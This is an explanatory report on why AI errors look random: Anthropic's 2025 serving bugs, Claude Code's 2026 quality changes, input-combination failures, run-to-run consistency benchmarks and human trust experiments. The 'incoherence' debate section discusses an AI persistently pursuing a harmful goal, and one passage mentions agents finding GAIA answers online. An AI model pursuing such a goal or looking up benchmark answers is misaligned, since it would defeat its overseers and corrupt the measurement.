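The routing error came first, on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of its Sonnet 4 model that could take in a million tokens at once, and a bug sent some ordinary, shorter requests to those servers, where they got worse answers. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how the service spread requests across its servers, which unintentionally sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's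 programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

Other customers saw almost nothing. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

Even on Anthropic's own service, users had contradictory experiences because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Suppose users each send 50 messages and the error rate is 0.8%. If every message were routed independently, about a third of the users would get at least one bad answer, and most of those would get only one. If each user stayed on one server, one user in 125 would get 50 bad answers and the rest would get none. The average error rate is the same, but in the second case a few users would be sure that Claude had become much worse, while everyone they asked would say it was working normally.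 The real system was somewhere between these two cases.

The fault that corrupted tokens began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured its servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for running neural networks. An optimisation meant to speed up the servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked a question in English got a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. A stray Thai word is easy to recognise as a fault, unlike a slightly worse answer from a misrouted request. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

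### The compiler bug

The compiler bug had a longer history. To choose the next token, Claude's software takes the most probable tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 99% or 99.9%. It then draws from that set. On TPUs, a model is spread over many chips, so the software has to compare probabilities across chips to rank the tokens.

The model computed these probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but part of the TPU works natively in 32 bits. The compiler, which translates the engineers' code into instructions for the chip, therefore converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token could then disagree, and that token sometimes dropped out of the draw. In the earlier EarSpeak example, where "table" had a probability of 73% and "desk" had the rest, dropping "table" would make "desk"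 certain.

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes went missing at temperature zero, and they added a workaround for that case. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code to fix a mismatch in precision and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause.

But the workaround had also been hiding a different bug. The software used an operation called approximate top-k, which quickly finds the most probable tokens but may make small mistakes about the least probable ones that should hardly matter. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, a compiler bug sometimes made the operation return completely wrong results and lose the most probable token.

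The bug was also a Heisenbug: its behaviour changed depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The engineers eventually isolated a short piece of code that reproduced the fault on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors.

This explains how the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A user might send it when the server's load produced a harmless batch size, then send it again a minute later when the batch was one of the sizes that triggered the bug. Anthropic says it never reduces the quality of its models because of demand or server load. It may well never do so intentionally, but a bug that depends on batch size can still make quality vary with load.

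Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and removed the new code from that model on 4 September. It removed the code from Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems consistent with the bug. The engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but they removed the code there too as a precaution. They also switched to an exact version of top-k, which was slightly less efficient.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

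Anthropic tests new versions on benchmarks, has engineers try them out, and releases them to a small group first. It gives several reasons why these checks didn't catch the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a corrupted token doesn't necessarily spoil the final answer that a benchmark scores. The faults had different symptoms on different platforms, and the result "looked like random, inconsistent degradation," in Anthropic's words. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

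The evaluations were also too noisy to reveal the fault reliably. Suppose a model gets 80% on a test of 1,000 questions. If the routing error sent 0.8% of the questions to the wrong servers, and the model got all of those wrong, its score would fall by about 0.6 points. Chance alone typically moves such a score by about 1.3 points. The test could more easily have detected the fault in its worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, but only if it had been running on the live service then. Anthropic has since said it will run its quality tests continuously on the live systems.

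InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes a critic, the programmer Mike Hearn, who found the apparent absence of unit tests the most interesting part of the story. A unit test automatically checks one small piece of code against a known right answer. It would suit a bug like this better than a benchmark, because a missing top token is wrong however well the model recovers afterwards. But a test with a single batch size could easily have passed. The testers would have had to know to vary the batch size, the model configuration and the surrounding operations, and they would still have faced the problem of covering the combinations.

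### Claude Code in spring 2026

Users of Claude Code complained again of declining quality in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product and says that the service that runs the models was unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the tool's default "reasoning effort", which controls how long the model thinks before answering, because long waits had made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April. On 16 April, it added an instruction telling the model to keep its messages short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but scores later fell by 3% on one test in a broader set, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. In both cases the software did what its developers had told it to do, so neither change was a bug in the usual sense.

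The remaining change, on 26 March, did contain a bug, which is a clear example of an interaction fault. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer back to why it made each edit. To save money when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the old reasoning once. Instead, after one such break, it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. As the model lost more of the record of its reasons, it seemed forgetful to users, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. Anthropic thinks the bug also made some users reach their usage limits faster, because the deletions kept forcing the service to reprocess text it would otherwise have had in storage.

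The bug got through code reviews by people and by software, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and most tests don't include an idle period. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One changed how messages queued on the company's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed the model's thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

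As in 2025, the faults overlapped and affected different people at different times. In early April, someone who chose high effort and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing, while a colleague who kept the default setting and left a session idle over a long lunch could have had both problems. The complaints also outlasted some of the causes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported on the discontent on 14 April, when an up-to-date copy of Claude Code had none of the three problems. Anthropic had fixed the caching bug on 10 April and did not add the instruction about short messages until 16 April.

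Nobody outside Anthropic could see the batch size involved in the compiler bug, but here every user knew whether they had just come back from a break. In the earlier model, the trigger belonged to $x$ and not only to $z$. A user who suspected the connection could have tested it by leaving one session idle and comparing it with a fresh one. Users could also see the lower effort setting, since Anthropic announced it in the program. These faults looked random mainly because several of them overlapped and few users had reason to suspect that an hour's pause mattered.

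A user with enough records could show that something had changed. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions in April. She concluded that the tool had stopped thinking deeply and was breaking off its reasoning early, which fits both the lower effort setting and the deleted reasoning. Few users have that many sessions to compare, and even she could describe only the symptoms, because finding the causes required access to Anthropic's code.

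Like Anthropic, OpenAI has had this trouble. In October 2025, it investigated complaints about Codex, its programming tool, and found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) attributes the complaints to a combination of changes in behaviour over time and smaller, specific problems.

### Harmless changes that combine inside a trained model

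The Claude faults were in the software around the model. A trained model can also fail on a combination of conditions even when all the software works correctly, because two changes to its input that are harmless separately can together cause an error.

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that answers questions about images. It correctly answered "Black" to a question about a photograph. It gave the same answer when they blurred the photograph slightly, and when they instead replaced a few letters in the question with similar-looking characters, as happens when software misreads a scanned page. When they made both changes at once, it answered "Brown".

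Testing the most extreme conditions would have missed this failure. Wan and Wang tried 400 combinations of image and text changes on the same question, and only four caused a failure. The strongest blur with the heaviest misspelling was not one of them. This can happen because they generated each level of misspelling separately, so the heavier version could alter different letters.

They ran the same tests on 1,500 questions with four open models. For Qwen2.5-VL and the newer Qwen3-VL, they selected the questions that the model answered correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes. Between 26% and 29% of these questions went wrong under at least one combination of changes, although fewer than 0.6% of the individual combinations failed. An average over all combinations would hide these failures and make the models look almost perfectly robust.

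Most of these failures are repeatable, so noise explains few of them. The models always took the highest-scoring token, and when Wan and Wang reran the failed cases, about 90% failed again. Of the matching cases that had passed, fewer than 1% failed on the second run.

Testing pairs of conditions seems to be a weaker safeguard for a trained model than for ordinary software. Wan and Wang built sets of 25 tests that covered every pairing of the type and strength of the two changes. On average, these sets found only 53% to 57% of the vulnerable Qwen questions, whereas testing all pairs could have caught 97% of the medical-device flaws, although the two figures measure different things. Real inputs also vary in more than two ways at once. *TESTNAV* (2026) counts 1,296 versions of a single input from four types of change at six levels each.

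The way a model chooses between answers helps to explain such failures. Call the lead of the right answer over the wrong one, measured in log-probability, the margin $m$. If two changes affect the margin independently, their effects add up:

$$m_{\text{both}} = m_{\text{image}} + m_{\text{text}} - m_{\text{original}}$$

Suppose the margin is 1.0 for the original question, 0.4 with only the image changed and 0.3 with only the text changed. The model gives the right answer in all three cases. With both changes, the formula gives a margin of 0.4 + 0.3 − 1.0 = −0.3, so the model gives the wrong answer.

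Duan, Lin and Yang (2026), in *VLTest*, checked how often this simple addition accounts for a failure. They collected about 85,000 cases where they could read the model's scores and the model handled each change correctly on its own but failed on the two together. In 83.5% of them, the sum predicted the wrong answer. In the other 16.5%, the sum predicted the right answer but the model still failed, so the two changes must also have affected each other.

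Most of these failures need only a correct answer that the model slightly favours and two conditions that each weaken that preference a little, not an elaborate interaction inside the model. Larger models may have fewer of these failures. Duan and colleagues found 20% to 29% fewer joint failures per test in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters than in one with 8 billion. They also found them in two commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, although both are well behind the models of late 2026.

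The user can't see how close the system is to a wrong answer or which conditions push it closer. If Saira asks EarSpeak the colour of a coat while she is walking, movement may blur the picture slightly and the speech recogniser may get a letter wrong. EarSpeak might have answered correctly with only one of these errors, but the two together can produce a wrong answer. When she asks again, she is standing a little differently and the recogniser spells the question correctly, so she gets the right answer and can't tell what went wrong the first time.

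## How much of AI error is inconsistent from run to run?

Researchers can measure part of an AI system's unpredictability by giving it the same task several times. If the system succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, the outcome must depend on something that differs between them, such as the random choice of tokens or the load on the server. If it fails every time, the cause is probably something the attempts share, such as the task itself or the model's weights.

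Average accuracy doesn't show whether an AI agent fails at the same tasks each time. Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks repeatedly. The first always solves the same eight and fails the other two. The second has an 80% chance of solving each task on each attempt, so it may fail today at a task it solved yesterday. Over many attempts, both have an accuracy of 80%.

### Scoring repeated attempts

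Outcome consistency measures how close a system comes to always succeeding or always failing when it repeats the same task. Rabanser and colleagues score each task as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the probability that the agent solves it, and average the scores over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always or never solves it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. The steady agent's outcome consistency is 1, while the erratic agent's is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

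Two other measures describe what happens over $k$ attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For $T$ tasks with success probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right] \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^k$$

With five attempts, the steady agent scores 0.8 on both pass@5 and pass^5. The erratic agent scores above 0.999 on pass@5 but only about 0.33 on pass^5. A programmer who can test five versions of a program and keep one that works would prefer the erratic agent, but an airline answering refund requests would not, because two customers with the same claim could get opposite answers. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that approves a refund in three out of five identical attempts and refuses it in the other two, which gives an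 outcome consistency of 0.04.

Outcome consistency doesn't directly show how much of the error is inconsistent, because an agent that fails every task also scores 1. A more direct measure is the chance that a second attempt would succeed after the first one failed. If $C$ is the outcome consistency, this chance is

$$P(\text{success on retry} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{\text{mean of } p(1-p)}{\text{mean of } (1-p)} = \frac{(1-C)/4}{1-\text{accuracy}}$$

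It is 0 for the steady agent and 0.8 for the erratic one.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works as an airline's customer-service representative and changes bookings or issues refunds for a simulated customer. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Their protocol calls for five runs of each task at temperature zero, where rounding and server load can still change the answers. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so they ran on their default settings.

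The models date from March 2024 to May 2026. In late November 2026, the newest models in the team's online results, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, were still GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The findings don't cover the stronger models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released since.

The table shows results for seven of the models on GAIA. The accuracy and consistency figures come from the tracker's GAIA page, Princeton's *Benchmark*, and the last column is calculated from them using the retry formula.

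| Model | Released | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Estimated chance that a retry fixes a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 12.9% | 0.84 | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.73 | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.73 | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.83 | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 34% |
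| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 24% |

The estimates include a correction for the small number of runs. An agent with a 50% chance of succeeding at each task should score 0 for consistency, but with five runs it would score 0.2 on average, because it would sometimes succeed or fail every time by luck. The correction therefore increases the gap between the observed consistency and 1 by a quarter, which lowers GPT-5.5's consistency from 0.60 to 0.50.

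Across all 15 models on this benchmark, the estimated chance that a retry would fix a failure ranges from 6% to 34%, so most failures would happen again if someone reran the task.

The reverse risk, that the AI fails after succeeding, matters more to someone who trusts it because it worked last time. By the same calculation, GPT-5.5 has about a 20% chance of failing a GAIA question on the next attempt after solving it, and Gemini 3.5 Flash has about a 6% chance. Over two attempts at a question, GPT-5.5 would succeed at least once about 75% of the time and both times about 50% of the time.

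Some of this variation comes from outside the models. Web pages can change between runs, and the software that plays the customer on τ-bench may phrase its replies differently each time. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the higher temperatures that sometimes give the best accuracy.

### Has consistency improved?

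Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents' accuracy rose rapidly over two years but their reliability improved only slightly, and hardly at all on the GAIA benchmark. Their overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success.

Whether newer models have better outcome consistency depends on the developer. GPT-5.5 answered almost twice as many GAIA questions correctly as GPT-5.2, but its consistency rose only from 0.58 to 0.60. Google's models improved more clearly, from 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.84 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. However, a retry would fix a larger share of the newer Flash model's failures than of the older one's, because the number of questions it failed every time fell even faster than its run-to-run variation.

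Claude 3 Haiku was as consistent as Gemini 3.5 Flash because it nearly always failed. Even with the same 12.9% chance of success on every question, it would have scored 0.55 for consistency. The paper also reports that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more. That may be true, but the finding calls for caution because a weak model can also get a high consistency score simply because it can't do the tasks.

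Consistency can differ a lot between agents of similar ability. The agent that ranked first for overall reliability on GAIA had an accuracy of 68.5%, only about six points above GPT-5.5, but its consistency was 0.84, compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.5. This supports the paper's case for measuring reliability separately rather than assuming that a capable enough model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model with perfect accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from that. They also accept that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who uses an AI for brainstorming wants different ideas each time.

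The results on τ-bench are too few for fine comparisons. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an outcome consistency of 0.795, and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 0.829. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 attempts, which would mean three runs of each task instead of the planned five. With three runs, the gap in consistency is a difference of one task, because GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six tasks and GPT-5.5 on five.

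These figures are not comparable with those in the paper's first draft. The draft's formula mistakenly gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results, whether the agent had succeeded once or four times out of five. According to Princeton, four readers pointed this out and the team corrected it. The team also blocked several ways for agents to find GAIA's answers, including copies on the web.

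Agents varied in how they worked as well as in whether they succeeded. They usually chose similar kinds of action on each run, such as searching or opening a file, but in a different order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for choosing the same mix of actions and 0.53 for performing them in the same order. This variation may not matter to a user who sees only the answer, but it makes the agent's work harder to audit, and a different order can cause new errors.

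### Rewording the task and breaking the tools

People rarely repeat a request word for word, so Rabanser and colleagues also had a language model write five new versions of each task. They asked for the kind of text real users type, with abbreviations, small typos and incomplete sentences, but with all the original information. They divided the agent's accuracy on the new versions by its accuracy on the originals, capping the result at 1.

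On GAIA, the scores ranged from 0.66 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.88, so its accuracy fell from 79% to about 70% when the questions looked more like ordinary typing. GPT-5.5 scored 0.91 on GAIA and 1.00 on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that such changes to the questions matter less on τ-bench because an agent has only a few valid actions to choose from. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a different web search, and every later step builds on that search.

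This score probably understates how much wording matters, because it compares averages. If rewording made an agent fail ten questions it used to solve and solve ten others it used to fail, the score would still be 1, just as accuracy hardly moved in the server-load experiments.

Users can see their own wording, so they could in principle learn which phrasings work, but they would have to try several versions of many requests and know the right answer to each. Someone who asks only once can't know that another phrasing would have worked.

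The researchers also gave each of the agents' tool calls a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout, a server error or incomplete data. Agents appeared to cope very well. On GAIA, every model kept at least 95% of its accuracy except GPT-5.2, which kept 62%.

But the test was milder than it sounds. In the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. The agent receives a fault only if all three retries fail:

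$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021$$

That is about one call in 48. The high scores show that agents can succeed despite occasional tool failures, but not how they would perform if a tool failed a fifth of the time.

### Does the agent know when it has failed?

Faults that follow no pattern give the user no warning, but an agent that could recognise its own failures could provide one. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. They chose this method because users of commercial models usually can't see the models' internal probabilities.

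Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a well-calibrated agent is 80% confident in each of a hundred answers, about 80 of them should be correct. The paper's calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

Discrimination is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. The researchers paired every success with every failure and calculated the share of pairs in which the agent had been more confident about the success. A score of 1 means the agent was more confident about the success in every pair, while random confidence ratings would score about 0.5.

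An AI's confidence can be well calibrated without discriminating between correct and incorrect outputs. Suppose EarSpeak is right 99% of the time and reports 99% confidence with every word. Its calibration is perfect, but Saira can't use it to tell which words to doubt. If its confidence dropped to 40% just before most of its mistakes, she could see when a mistake was more likely, and the fault would no longer be unpatterned.

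Recent models have made more progress on calibration than on discrimination. On GAIA, calibration rose from 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.79 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The newer model's confidence matched its overall accuracy more closely, but was little better than chance at picking out the failures. OpenAI's models changed in the same way but by less, with calibration rising from 0.81 to 0.88 and discrimination falling from 0.80 to 0.76 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

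On τ-bench, calibration improved from 0.73 to 0.89 between the same two OpenAI models, and discrimination from 0.57 to 0.72. Rabanser and colleagues think the customer's replies may help, since an annoyed customer is a sign that something has gone wrong. The discrimination figure is rough because GPT-5.5 failed only about 16 attempts. They also report that on this test, most models' confidence was not useful for deciding which answers to withhold, and that only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

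### Splitting error into bias and variance

Another study measures inconsistency as a share of error from the start. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a standard result from statistics:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of its answers around their own average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has a squared error of 4, but its average is correct, so all of the error comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share that comes from variance "error incoherence":

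$$\text{Incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

It is 0 for the model that always answers 12 and 1 for the other.

When answers are only right or wrong and the system gets a task right with probability $p$, its error on that task is $1-p$. This is the sum of a squared bias, $(1-p)^2$, and a variance, $p(1-p)$. The average variance divided by the average error equals the chance that a retry fixes a failure, so the GAIA estimates of that chance are also estimates of the share of error that comes from variance.

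The two approaches give different results when a model is always wrong but in a new way each time. Its outcome consistency is 1, because it never succeeds, but a measure that compares the answers themselves will count their differences as variance. This matters to a user, since getting three different answers to the same question is a warning even if all three are wrong.

Hägele and colleagues studied the reasoning models of summer 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3. The tasks included hard science questions, general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software and questions about how a model would behave in safety-related situations. The team also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest value of a mathematical function.

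Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was the most robust finding, and it held for every task and model tested. The effect was especially strong when a model happened to think for longer than it usually did about the same question.

When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, the variance share fell slightly, so longer thinking probably doesn't cause inconsistency by itself. It is more likely that a model reasons for unusually long when it has already gone off track, which can happen differently on each run. If so, unusual length could be a useful warning. If EarSpeak normally answered in a second and then took five, Saira would have a reason to doubt the word before she heard it.

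On easy tasks, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger models, but on hard tasks size made no difference or increased that share. The clearest evidence that more capable systems are less coherent came from a survey of expert opinion on how coherent various systems were, and from the small models that imitated an optimiser. In those small models, bias fell faster than variance as size increased. The two Flash models on GAIA show a similar pattern, since the failures that happened every time declined faster than the inconsistent ones. But two models from one company are weak evidence of a general trend, and the question is still open for real language models.

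Averaging several answers reduces the variance, as statistical theory predicts. If a model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3, variance makes up 75% of its error. The average of three independent answers has a variance of 1 and the same bias, so the total error falls from 4 to 2 and the variance share to 50%. No number of samples removes the bias. Hägele and colleagues also point out that averaging may be impractical for an agent whose actions are irreversible, since it can't send three different payments and keep the average. (Voting over repeated runs has the same limits.)

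### The dispute over "incoherence"

Hägele and colleagues argued from these results that if the errors of capable models come mostly from variance, future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a system persistently and competently pursuing the wrong goal. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns the second kind of failure. They still considered it dangerous to train a model towards a badly chosen goal, because the model would then pursue that goal consistently.

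Critics first objected to the study's use of "incoherence" to mean the share of a model's error that comes from variance. In ordinary language, an incoherent agent contradicts itself or can't follow a plan. By the study's definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would be perfectly coherent, and a model that almost never makes mistakes could be highly incoherent if its few mistakes varied from run to run. The critics saw little reason to think this measure could show whether a powerful AI would pursue a goal against people's interests.

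The researchers accepted part of this. One of them wrote that a more precise name would be "consistency of errors across samples", and that the original blog post had overstated some of its implications. The team revised the post to clarify that the measure concerns the make-up of the error, not its size. They agreed that the broken model counts as coherent. But they defended their main conclusion that if a capable model's errors vary from run to run, its bad behaviour is less likely to be the steady pursuit of one harmful goal.

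That defence is reasonable for the errors the study measured. It is weaker as a prediction about much more capable systems, because the method needs a known right answer, which nobody has for a model's long-term aims. The name matters less for the narrower question of whether a wrong answer will recur, and the variance share is a sensible measure of that.

Another objection is that the measure combines failures with different causes, of which one critic distinguished three. An agent may lose track of an important instruction after thousands of words of other work. It may never look for information that it could easily have found. Or it may take everything into account and still choose badly because its training gave it poor or conflicting guidance.

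The critic proposed separating them by repeating the instruction just before the decision. If this fixed the failure, the agent had probably lost track of the instruction. Researchers could also prompt the agent to ask for more information before it acts. The critic expected lost instructions to explain most of the inconsistency in long tasks, but offered no experimental results. Hägele and colleagues had described analysing complex incoherent behaviour in more natural settings as an open problem.

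This objection matters in practice, since a developer can't tell from a variance share of 40% what to repair. But it doesn't undermine the measurement, because a developer can measure how much of the error is inconsistent without yet knowing the cause.

### Failures that repeat exactly and still look random

Variation between runs is only one reason a fault can look random. Suppose EarSpeak had no internal noise but misnamed one picture in a hundred because of some intricate arrangement of pixels. The same picture would always get the same wrong name, so EarSpeak's outcome consistency would be 1. But Saira never points the camera at exactly the same scene twice, so the failures would still look random to her.

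When a researcher repeats a task, some of the hidden conditions ($z$ in the earlier model) stay the same, such as the exact pixels of a picture, while others change, such as the load on the server. Outcome consistency shows only how much the result depends on the conditions that change. Saira's ability to predict failures depends on how closely the failures follow what she can observe, and repeating the same task doesn't measure that.

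Errors can also be inconsistent from run to run but follow a pattern the user can recognise. If EarSpeak recognised tables only half the time, its outcome consistency on them would be 0, yet Saira could soon learn not to trust it about tables.

Real failures show the same difference. While checking their GAIA software, the Princeton team found that a missing component had made agents fail every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet. That fault was consistent and easy to describe, so a user could have learned to avoid it. The failures that Wan and Wang produced by combining harmless changes were also mostly repeatable, but few users could have guessed which combination would cause one.

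Rabanser and colleagues argue that fixed failures are easier to manage, because developers can identify the failing tasks and add safeguards. That works for a developer who can run the same tests again, but a user usually brings a new task. If the ten tasks are typical, a user who can't recognise which kinds of task the steady agent fails faces the same 20% risk of failure on each new task, whether they use the steady agent or the erratic one.

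Exact repetition can also mislead someone who checks an answer by asking again. If the erratic agent makes a mistake, its second attempt will probably contradict the first. The steady agent will fail again, and if it gives the same wrong answer, the user may take the match as confirmation. Saira would do better to move the camera a little before asking EarSpeak to look again, because a new picture changes the pixels as well as the conditions inside the machine.

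## Can people learn when an AI will fail if its errors are partly random?

People who regularly use an AI system form a mental model of it, which here means an idea of when it goes wrong. Most real failures probably follow a visible pattern only loosely, so it matters how much randomness there can be before people can no longer find the pattern. Bansal and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a game.

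### The assembly-line game

The players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs. They saw a series of objects on an assembly line and decided whether each one was defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer. Players could accept it or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer. They then saw the result.

Bansal and colleagues decided at random which objects counted as defective, so nobody could get better at spotting defects. Workers could only learn to recognise when the AI, Marvin, was wrong. In one version, for example, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else.

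Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. If Marvin is right with probability $p$, the average gain in cents from accepting its answer is

$$4p - 16(1-p) = 20p - 16$$

This is zero when $p$ is 0.8, so accepting is worthwhile only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time. Bansal and colleagues made the penalty large to imitate high-stakes decisions.

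They hired 25 workers for each version of the game and discarded the results of the lowest-scoring quarter, to remove people who weren't really trying. The rest gradually learned when to trust Marvin. One worker, playing the version with small circles, made a costly mistake and stopped trusting Marvin about small red circles, but kept accepting wrong answers about small blue ones. The worker then learned to override those too, made another mistake on a red one, and only then began treating all small circles alike. Most of this worker's wrong decisions came before round 45.

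Workers earned less when the rule was more complicated, such as "red squares and small circles" instead of "red squares". They also generally earned less when they could see more features of each object, which increases the number of possible rules.

### What random errors did to learning

Marvin's errors followed the rule exactly in those versions. Bansal and colleagues then made the rule less reliable by changing how often Marvin was wrong inside and outside the region the rule describes (the small circles, for example). The table shows the four conditions, with the average gains calculated from the payoffs.

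| Error rate outside the region | Error rate inside the region | Average gain from accepting outside | Average gain from accepting inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | +4 cents | −16 cents |
| 0% | 85% | +4 cents | −13 cents |
| 0% | 70% | +4 cents | −10 cents |
| 15% | 85% | +1 cent | −13 cents |

In every row, the best policy is to accept Marvin's answer outside the region and compute inside it. When Marvin was never wrong outside the region, the share of workers who chose the best action rose with practice and reached 100%, although more randomness inside the region made it harder to learn when to trust Marvin. When Marvin also made errors outside the region, the share stayed near 50%.

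The pattern was still there in that condition, since Marvin was more than five times as likely to be wrong inside the region as outside, but the stray errors made each mistake less informative. If Marvin is never wrong outside the region, every mistake must be inside it, so one mistake about a small red circle and another about a small blue circle prove that colour isn't part of the rule. With stray errors, the two mistakes no longer rule out colour, because either might be a stray, and the worker has to keep count of how often Marvin is wrong about each kind of object. If a quarter of all objects were in the region, about 35% of Marvin's mistakes would be strays.

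The stray errors also made finding the rule less profitable. Accepting Marvin's answer outside the region earned an average of 1 cent instead of 4, and any one answer could lose the worker 16 cents. A worker would have to accept about 200 of these answers to clearly distinguish such a small average gain from luck. Some workers may have noticed the region and still decided that accepting answers elsewhere wasn't worth the risk.

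The 50% figure doesn't show that each worker was guessing either. If half of them always accepted and the other half always computed, exactly half would be right in every round.

Bansal and colleagues give three reasons why a real model's error boundary can look stochastic. A model may be kept simple so that it works well on new cases, which leaves some mistakes near its dividing line. The person may see different features from those the model uses, which is the representation mismatch described earlier. The model may also lack information that affects the outcome, or fail to capture how several factors interact. None of these involves noise inside the machine, though in a language model, sampling and rounding can blur the boundary further.

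The game was easier than real use in some ways. The objects had only a few visible features, and workers could always get the right answer with one click. They also found out immediately whether they had decided correctly, whereas Saira often never learns that EarSpeak was wrong. Discarding the lowest scores may also have removed people who tried to learn the rule and couldn't, and it left only about 19 workers in each condition. On the other hand, the workers used an unfamiliar system briefly, while a doctor might use the same one for years and know a lot about the patients.

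In all four conditions, the AI's error rate was higher in some cases than in others. The experiment therefore shows how randomness can hide a pattern from people, but it did not test what they do when there is no pattern.

### When an update changes the pattern

Even a pattern someone has learned perfectly can go out of date. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used the same game with 150 objects. Halfway through, they replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%.

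For some workers, the update only removed errors. If Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, for example, it was now wrong only about small blue squares. These workers did better after the update. For other workers, the new version also made mistakes about objects that the old one had got right, and these workers did worse than those who kept the old, less accurate Marvin.

The payoffs help explain how a more accurate AI could leave people worse off. A worker who always knows when to accept earns an average of 3.2 cents per object with the old version and 3.4 cents with the new one. The update is therefore worth at most 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects, while a worker who follows the old rule and accepts one wrong answer loses 16 cents.

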